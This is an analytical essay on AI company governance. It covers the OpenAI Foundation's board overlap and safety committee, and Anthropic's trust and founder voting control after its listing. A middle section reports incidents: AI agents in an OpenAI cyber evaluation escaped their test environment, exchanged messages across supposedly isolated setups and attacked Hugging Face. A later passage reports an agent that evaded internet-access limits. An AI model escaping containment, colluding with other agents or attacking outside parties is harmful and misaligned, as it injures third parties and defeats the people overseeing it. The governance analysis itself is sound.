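Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's condition, which requires at least two directors who are not on Group's board. California's wording is less clear, because it requires "at least one current NFP director" besides the committee's chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was a director in October 2025, Christiano does not qualify, and one of the original directors has to leave Group's board. OpenAI seems to have intended such a move at first, since it wrote that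 a second director would "transition" to the Foundation alone. That move would have reduced the number of shared directors, but appointing a newcomer left it at nine.

The overlap matters most when the Foundation has to judge Group's decisions. Suppose Group's directors approve the release of a risky model because a delay would endanger a funding round. The Foundation's board should then ask whether those directors ignored the mission and whether to replace them. Nine of its eleven members would be judging their own conduct. Kolter and Christiano could object, but they would need votes from four others who had probably supported the release. On a board of eleven, the Foundation would need six directors who don't also sit on Group's board to outvote those who do.

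A director who sits on both boards must legally serve only the mission when acting for the Foundation but, on most matters, balance it against shareholders' interests when acting for Group. California requires these directors to attend yearly training on their duties. Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so the directors who supervise Group learn their duties partly from one of its officers.

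OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to keep the mission and the business together and avoid "fragmented governance". This defense has some merit, because a fully separate Foundation board would know less about the company and depend more on what its managers chose to report. The single board that ran everything in 2023 still dismissed Altman, so shared directors can act against a chief executive if they want to, but they cannot provide a second opinion. The Danish research also counts against OpenAI's arrangement, because it found better results where a foundation's board was more separate from the company's management.

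Not For Private Gain argues that if most of the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to Group, the chief effect of the Class N stock is to strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. Investors who wanted a new chief executive could not elect a board to appoint one, and the charity's beneficiaries have no vote, so six such directors could keep Altman in office for as long as they liked.

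### The safety committee in 2026

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony at Musk's trial in May. He said that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its questions before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions, and that the company had never resisted. This is encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence if the public knew which models the committee had delayed, for how long and at what cost to the company.

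The summer's incidents were a harder test. In a cybersecurity evaluation in July, OpenAI's own AI agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them joined the attack. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the warnings that came first:

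- In May a team at OpenAI noticed agents in separate test environments exchanging messages, but did not understand how serious this was.
- On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On July 4 agents crashed an internal server.
- On July 7, after fixing the server, the company resumed its cyber evaluations.

The attack followed within a week. OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible about a week later, and only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

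The public does not know whether anyone told the committee about the warnings. The committee's only known involvement came afterwards, when OpenAI said it would oversee the investigation. The decisions in June and July fell within the committee's remit, which covers developing models as well as releasing them. But the power to halt a release does little about harm a model causes during testing, unless the committee hears about the tests.

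As chair, Kolter is entitled to whatever Group's board regularly receives, plus anything else that board gets about AI safety. If managers tell the board nothing, this rule entitles him to nothing. Directors who know of no warnings are also hard to hold liable for poor oversight, so neither board has a strong legal reason to ask for more.

In August, OpenAI paused some training and testing after finding that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest risk level in its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. On August 18 it promised new safeguards and an update to the framework. It restarted its largest training run on August 28 and began releasing Astra in early September. According to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, the committee has the final say on such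 releases. The report adds that Kolter had made no public comment on the incidents, and that OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about his view of the company's approach to safety.

In late September OpenAI announced another pause, this time for its most capable models, after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

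These decisions were costly, and they are evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI always puts its products first. They are weaker evidence about the Foundation, because Altman's managers may have made them alone. If the committee ordered the pause or the shelving, the charity's control worked. If the managers did, the public learned only that the managers were cautious in September, and they could decide differently next time. A dated list of the committee's requests and the company's responses would show who decided without revealing technical secrets.

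### The critics' assessment and OpenAI's answer

Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments in early September. It found that OpenAI was complying with five and presumed that it was complying with another eight. It called three potentially broken: the rule that only the mission may be considered on safety issues, the promise to give the Foundation the staff and resources it needs, and the requirement that a majority of directors be independent. The rest were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

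The complaint about staff is the strongest of the three. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the critics found no public sign that anyone works full time to help it supervise Group. The Foundation had hired people to give away money but had no chief executive of its own. At the trial, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and said that Group was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

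Under the California memorandum, Group must provide the services and people the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. If the committee lacks staff, the most likely reason is therefore that the Foundation's directors have not insisted on getting them. That may be because nine of them also sit on Group's board, which would receive the request.

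The charge that Group broke the mission-only rule is harder to support. The incidents show that OpenAI supervised its agents badly, but directors can be careless while considering only the mission. Proving a breach would require minutes or messages showing that they weighed revenue or investors. The critics allege only a potential breach, and much of their case rests on what OpenAI has not disclosed. The company may have given the committee help that outsiders don't know about.

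The critics also found that the Preparedness Framework was out of date. OpenAI had last revised it in April 2025, before the recapitalization, and it did not reflect the committee's power to stop a release. The company had intended to add safeguards for critical capabilities before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the safeguards were in place.

OpenAI came closest to answering the critics publicly with the choice of Christiano, which supplied the missing second director soon after they complained about it. In the announcement, Taylor said that Christiano's experience would strengthen the committee's work, and the OpenAI Foundation added that its governance was stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. The announcement did not address the committee's staff or its part in the Hugging Face incident.

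Christiano does not look like a director chosen to be agreeable. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later advised the American government on testing advanced models. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of such a catastrophe at 15% over three years. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk, and he asked outsiders to judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He has one of eleven votes on the Foundation's board, but on the committee his technical knowledge may count for more than his vote.

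### What a listing would change

*OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked the July appointments of Vélez and Vince to a possible stock-market listing in 2027. Altman has since said that the company's plans are delayed.

A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the Class N stock carries the power to appoint directors however small the Foundation's ordinary stake becomes. Issuing new shares that vote for directors would in most cases require the Foundation's approval. California would also get its 21 days' notice if the listing reduced the Class N rights. The Foundation's directors could still choose to give up the Class N stock, which would take six votes under an ordinary majority. Investors and bankers who thought the charity's powers were holding down the share price might press the directors to do so, or to accept a narrower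 role for the safety committee.

Selling new shares would reduce the Foundation's ordinary stake and make it easier for other shareholders to remove directors. If the stake fell to 15%, the others would need about 78% of their votes to remove a director, compared with 90% when the Foundation held 26%. That would still be difficult, but a few large funds and Microsoft could make the threat of removal credible, and a director who had voted for an expensive delay might be the first target.

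If OpenAI listed its shares, it would probably count as a controlled company because the Foundation alone elects its directors. It could then opt out of some of the exchange's rules on independent directors, but its commitments to the attorneys general would still require a majority of independent directors and the three independent committees. A listing would also make it easier for shareholders to sue over a failure to balance profit and mission, because it would lower the minimum stake they need.

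Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights would remain in force after a public listing. A prospectus would have to disclose much of this, because buyers need to know who elects the board, which directors do business with the company and what it takes to dismiss the chief executive. Investors would also want to know about any halted release that affected revenue, so the committee would find it harder to use its main power without the public knowing.

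## Anthropic's trust and its founders' company

At OpenAI, eleven people can replace the company's directors, and nine of them are directors themselves. Anthropic gave this power to outsiders. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and do not sit on its board, elects a majority of the directors. Since Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, Founder LLC has controlled nearly every other shareholder vote. Its members are the seven co-founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, who is president and chairs the board. Whether anyone could dismiss Dario Amodei depends on how the powers of the Trust and Founder LLC interact.

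### The design of 2023

When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it argued that customers and suppliers can protect themselves by bargaining with a company, but that the general public has no contract with it. Anthropic expected AI to bring the public unusually large harms and benefits. Its status as a public benefit corporation lets it weigh the public's interests but gives the public no way to replace a director who ignores them. The trustees can replace such a director, and the trust has the same legal purpose as the company.

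Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Jason Matheny ran the research organisation RAND, Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah led global health and development charities, and Zach Robinson was interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US. The fifth was Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so a trustee who falls out with the others can lose the post within a year.

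Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano the following April. The remaining trustees were slow to replace them. In October 2025 the trust had only four members: Shah, Bahl, Robinson and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Shah was still the chair a year later, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard on the company's first public filing.

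The trustees also have a right to advance notice of some decisions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong contributor loops (2026), the charter in force before the listing required notice before the company transferred a sufficiently capable model to someone else, or before a majority of the shares changed hands. An earlier version set the notice period for a large share transfer at five days. Trustees who object cannot veto the transaction, but they can tell the directors they elected to oppose it, and replace any who refuse.

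The trustees would not have learned of a skipped safety test from this notice. They would have depended on their directors to tell them and on their agreement with the company on access to information, which Morley, Berger and Simmerman described.

### Four seats, filled slowly

In 2023 Anthropic said the trustees would elect a majority of the board within four years. An earlier charter set the deadline at May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic had raised about $13.7 billion by November 2024, so the trustees could probably have had their majority by the summer of 2025 if the board made its determination promptly.

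Directors chosen by the trust became a majority of Anthropic's board in April 2026, when they held four of the seven seats. They were Jay Kreps, a software executive; Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The other three directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei, elected by the common shareholders, and Yasmin Razavi, elected by investors with preferred shares.

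The majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and loops found his seat still empty on October 7. His departure left three directors elected by the trustees and three elected by others. The charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote, so for more than four months he could have decided any ordinary question on which the board split evenly.

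There is no sign that the board split, and finding a good candidate may take months. But the trustees had waited almost three years for a majority, then let it lapse while the company prepared to go public and give its founders new voting power. The trustees' right to appoint directors does little to constrain a chief executive if they don't use it.

### Five classes of shares

The founders had no extra votes until 2026. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cited two people who said the supervoting power was meant to insulate the founders from pressure by outside shareholders. By September the company was asking its existing shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

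Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus filed on November 17, describes the result. Anthropic (2026) announced that the registration took effect on November 18 and that trading was due to start on November 19. The sale closed on November 20.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
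| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors, a majority of the board | No |
| F | Founder LLC, with a single share | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The Class F share gives Anthropic's founders 50.1% of the votes. The prospectus warns that this voting power does not depend on their economic stake and that new share issues will not dilute it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report. On this account, the founders could sell all their ordinary shares and keep their votes, whereas Elon Musk would have to keep about 3% of SpaceX to go on choosing most of its board.

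The seven founders also vote as ordinary shareholders. After the listing, each founder's own holding carried about 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express. Together these holdings carried about 11.2%, which brings the founders' combined share of the general vote to about 61%.

No founder controls the Class F share alone. Each continuing founder has one vote inside Founder LLC (Financial Express), and any four of the seven can direct how the LLC votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Dario Amodei needs three other founders to agree with him, and any four can overrule him, so he has much less personal power than Mark Zuckerberg or Musk.

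### The seventh director

The prospectus says that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. The qualification seems to concern one seat. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which is a rewritten news report and not the best source, describes a board of seven. The trustees elect three directors, and shareholders elect another three in the general vote, where the founders have a majority. The trustees nominate the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

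Anthropic counts as a controlled company because the trustees elect most of its board. The Standard reports that it used the resulting exemption from Nasdaq's rules on independent directors to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. The trust's power therefore lets a founder sit on a committee that can block the trustees' choice for the deciding seat.

Investors also appear to have lost their reserved board seat. Before the listing, preferred shareholders elected one director and common shareholders elected two. If HeadTopics is right, the holder of the Class F share now decides who fills all three seats.

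### How Dario Amodei could be dismissed

The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, because the prospectus gives them power only over directors. A dismissal needs a board vote, and under Delaware's default rule four votes are enough when all seven directors attend. If the Amodeis and the third director elected in the general vote all opposed it, the three directors whom the trustees elect outright and the seventh director would all have to vote for it.

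If one of the trustees' three directors hesitates to vote for dismissal, the trustees can replace that director without cause. So if enough trustees agree, they can count on three votes.

The trustees cannot be sure of a fourth vote. If the seventh director sides with him, Amodei stays in office by four votes to three, and the trustees cannot change the outcome unless the nominating committee, which includes his sister, lets them replace that director. If the seat is empty and every director attends, the vote is three to three and the motion fails. Amodei would not need a tie-breaking vote like the one in the earlier charter, and his conflict of interest would prevent him from using one.

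The trustees' majority is therefore weaker than it sounds. They can rely on three votes, but the fourth depends on a director whom both sides had to accept. That director might be very independent, and has good reason to be, since neither side can easily remove them. But the trustees cannot force a dismissal on their own.

Losing the job would not remove Amodei from the board, because his seat is filled by the general vote, in which the trustees take no part. Removing him as a director takes a majority of those votes. All the Class A shares together carry only 49.9%, so at least four founders would have to vote to use the Class F share against him. If he and Daniela both vote to keep him, four of the other five founders must vote for his removal. Otherwise he stays on the board with one vote in seven and a director's right to inspect the company's records.

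A dismissed chief executive might also keep his vote inside Founder LLC. That vote belongs to "continuing" founders, which suggests that founders lose it when they leave the company. If he were still a director, he could argue that he had not left.

The founders could also turn against him while the trustees supported him. Four founders could remove him from the board and fill all three seats that the general vote controls, including his. Their three directors would still need the vote of the seventh director, or of one of the trustees' directors, to dismiss him as chief executive. The seventh director may hold the deciding vote in either dispute.

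Amodei's opponents would probably not have to warn him because, unlike Joseph Adlerstein, he could not remove them with his own votes. He has no power over the trustees' directors and only one of the seven votes in Founder LLC. His position resembles Sam Altman's and would be stronger only if he could quickly remove the trustees.

### Ending the trust

Anthropic intended from the start that shareholders could override the trustees. In 2023 Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said that "failsafe" provisions let sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent. The required majorities would rise as the trust gained power, because by then the company would have had time to correct mistakes and the stakes would be higher.

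The charter in force in October 2026 contained no such mechanism. loops found that turning the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's own consent, and concluded that any way of overriding the trustees must be in the trust agreement. Anthropic had not then published that agreement, or a voting agreement to which the trust is apparently a party and which might limit whom the trustees may choose as directors. loops thought both documents might become public through the listing.

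Published accounts of the trust's rules since the listing disagree. According to one, ending the trust takes 85% of the votes. According to another, it takes the agreement of all seven founders and a majority of the shareholders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who read the October filing closely, concludes that the founders can overrule the trustees if the employees join them. The differences matter a great deal for the chief executive, but only the charter and the trust agreement can settle whether these are separate routes or different descriptions of one.

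If the 85% rule counts the general vote, the founders would have about 61% of it by acting together. They would need another 24 points, or roughly three fifths of the other shareholders' votes, so a few large funds could stop them.

If all seven founders must agree, any one of them can save the trust by refusing. The rule also requires a shareholder majority, but this protects the trustees only if the Class F share doesn't count towards it. Otherwise the founders would supply the majority themselves.

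Mowshowitz thinks the employees decide, which would explain why Anthropic created Class E shares. These give staff a vote on certain limited matters but no money.

In all these accounts, no one can end the trust if the founders are united in opposing it. Outside investors who dislike the trustees can therefore do nothing without support from founders. This makes the trustees' independence from investors quite secure, but their independence from the founders, who include the chief executive, is much less so.

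Suppose the seventh director sides with the trustees and the board dismisses Amodei. If four founders can direct the Class F share and most employees want him back, they might vote to end the trust. The right to elect the Class T directors would presumably then pass to the general vote, where Founder LLC has a majority, and a new board could reappoint him. This would take longer than OpenAI's reversal in 2023 because it would require a formal vote, but the staff would not have to threaten to leave or break any rules.

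### Two holders of power

The argument for the structure is that the trustees and the founders check each other. A merger or a change to the charter needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders, so the four directors the trustees choose can block it if they vote together, and so can the founders. The founders could not sell the company to a reckless bidder if the trustees objected, and trustees who lost their judgement could not break it up if the founders objected. Neither group has to worry that an activist investor will buy enough shares to replace it.

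Requiring two groups to agree works well against rash action, but it makes every change harder, including dismissing a chief executive who should go. If the trustees and the founders disagree about Amodei, he will usually stay.

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, raises the deeper objection that founders and employees could combine to remove the trustees. If so, the two powers are not really separate. The most likely cause of a dispute with the trustees is a safety decision that would cost the company money. The trustees hold no shares, but founders and employees hold shares that would lose value. Everyone with the power to remove the trustees would therefore have a financial reason to do so when the trustees' independence mattered most.

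However, a body that chooses its own members and that nobody can remove is entrenched too, and its members may become careless or wrong. OpenAI's Foundation has this weakness. Staff may also be better judges than one would expect given their wealth, since many of them know what the models can do and some joined Anthropic because of its concern with safety. If the founders need the employees' votes, the employees act as a check on the founders as well.

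But it is hard to see why a chief executive should have a say in removing the people who can start the process of dismissing him. Two rules would answer most of Tallarita's objection while still letting shareholders replace bad trustees. One would ignore the votes of any founder whose job was in dispute, and the other would bar any vote to end the trust for some months after a dismissal.

### When the founders leave

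The Standard reports that the Class F share will end once most of the founders are gone, and that Anthropic's board will then split into three groups of similar size, each serving three years. Mowshowitz expects the trustees to run the company from then on.

Until that point, fewer people may come to hold the founders' power. If a majority of the continuing founders always directs the share, three people would control 50.1% of the general vote once two of the seven founders have left.

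Most of the directors on this classified board would already be safe from ordinary shareholders, because only the trustees elect them. If each group contained one of the three seats open to the general vote, an investor who won every contest would need three annual meetings to take all three, and would still lack control, with three directors out of seven.

It might make the trustees wait up to three years to replace one of their directors who refused to act against a chief executive, unless the charter preserves their right to remove those directors without cause.

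The filing also provides for the possibility that the Class T share will disappear or pass to another holder. Anthropic told investors that such provisions "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The directors would still have to follow the charter's terms on public benefit. But as in any public benefit corporation, only shareholders could enforce that duty, and the public would no longer have the trust voting on its behalf.

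### Investors, critics and the record so far

Anthropic justifies the Class F share by calling its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to the filing as quoted by The Standard. This argument depends on the qualities of seven people, whereas the 2023 argument for the trust was about incentives and did not depend on who ran the company. The two arguments are compatible, but when a founder and the trustees disagree, the first supports the founder and the second supports the trustees.

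Before the filing, the research firm PitchBook (2026) treated founder control and the trust's survival as open questions. It scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 and thought the filing could move the score anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard. The filing confirmed founder control and the trust's survival. It also warned buyers that the structure could make directors harder to remove, and that the trustees' and founders' interests might differ from the buyers' own.

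Demand was strong despite these warnings. On November 17 Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later it sold 980 million at $83. When the banks used their full option to buy more, the total came to 1.127 billion shares, worth about $94 billion. The founders did not have to give up control to raise the money. Nobody can tell what the shares would have sold for with ordinary voting rights, though, and a buyer who expects fast growth may not care who elects the board.

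The critics doubt the trust more than the founders. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told reporters that the test will come when the public benefit is costly, according to HeadTopics. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the trustees can hold the company to account on safety only up to a point. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

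The trustees' choices partly support Mowshowitz's view. Christiano was the only AI safety researcher among the first five trustees, and the four directors they elected came from software, entertainment, government and medicine. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan has useful experience, because his company has to prove its products safe before selling them. But neither man could easily judge the quality of a test for a dangerous capability, so they would depend on staff, as most directors do.

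Decisions that Anthropic changed because of the trustees are also hard to identify. This is partly by design. In 2023 the company said it wanted the trustees to focus on extreme events and long-range risks, and did not expect them to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Managers may also drop a plan because they expect the trustees to object, and outsiders would never hear of it. But outsiders would also see no changed decisions if the trustees had no influence at all. Anthropic's trustees have not yet testified under oath at a trial, unlike the chair of OpenAI's safety committee, who did so in Musk's lawsuit.

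The trustees do have a public voice through Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which ends with a commentary by the trust. The company intends to publish such a report every year, which is more than the law requires. As with OpenAI's committee, a dated record of the trustees' objections and the company's responses would be better evidence.
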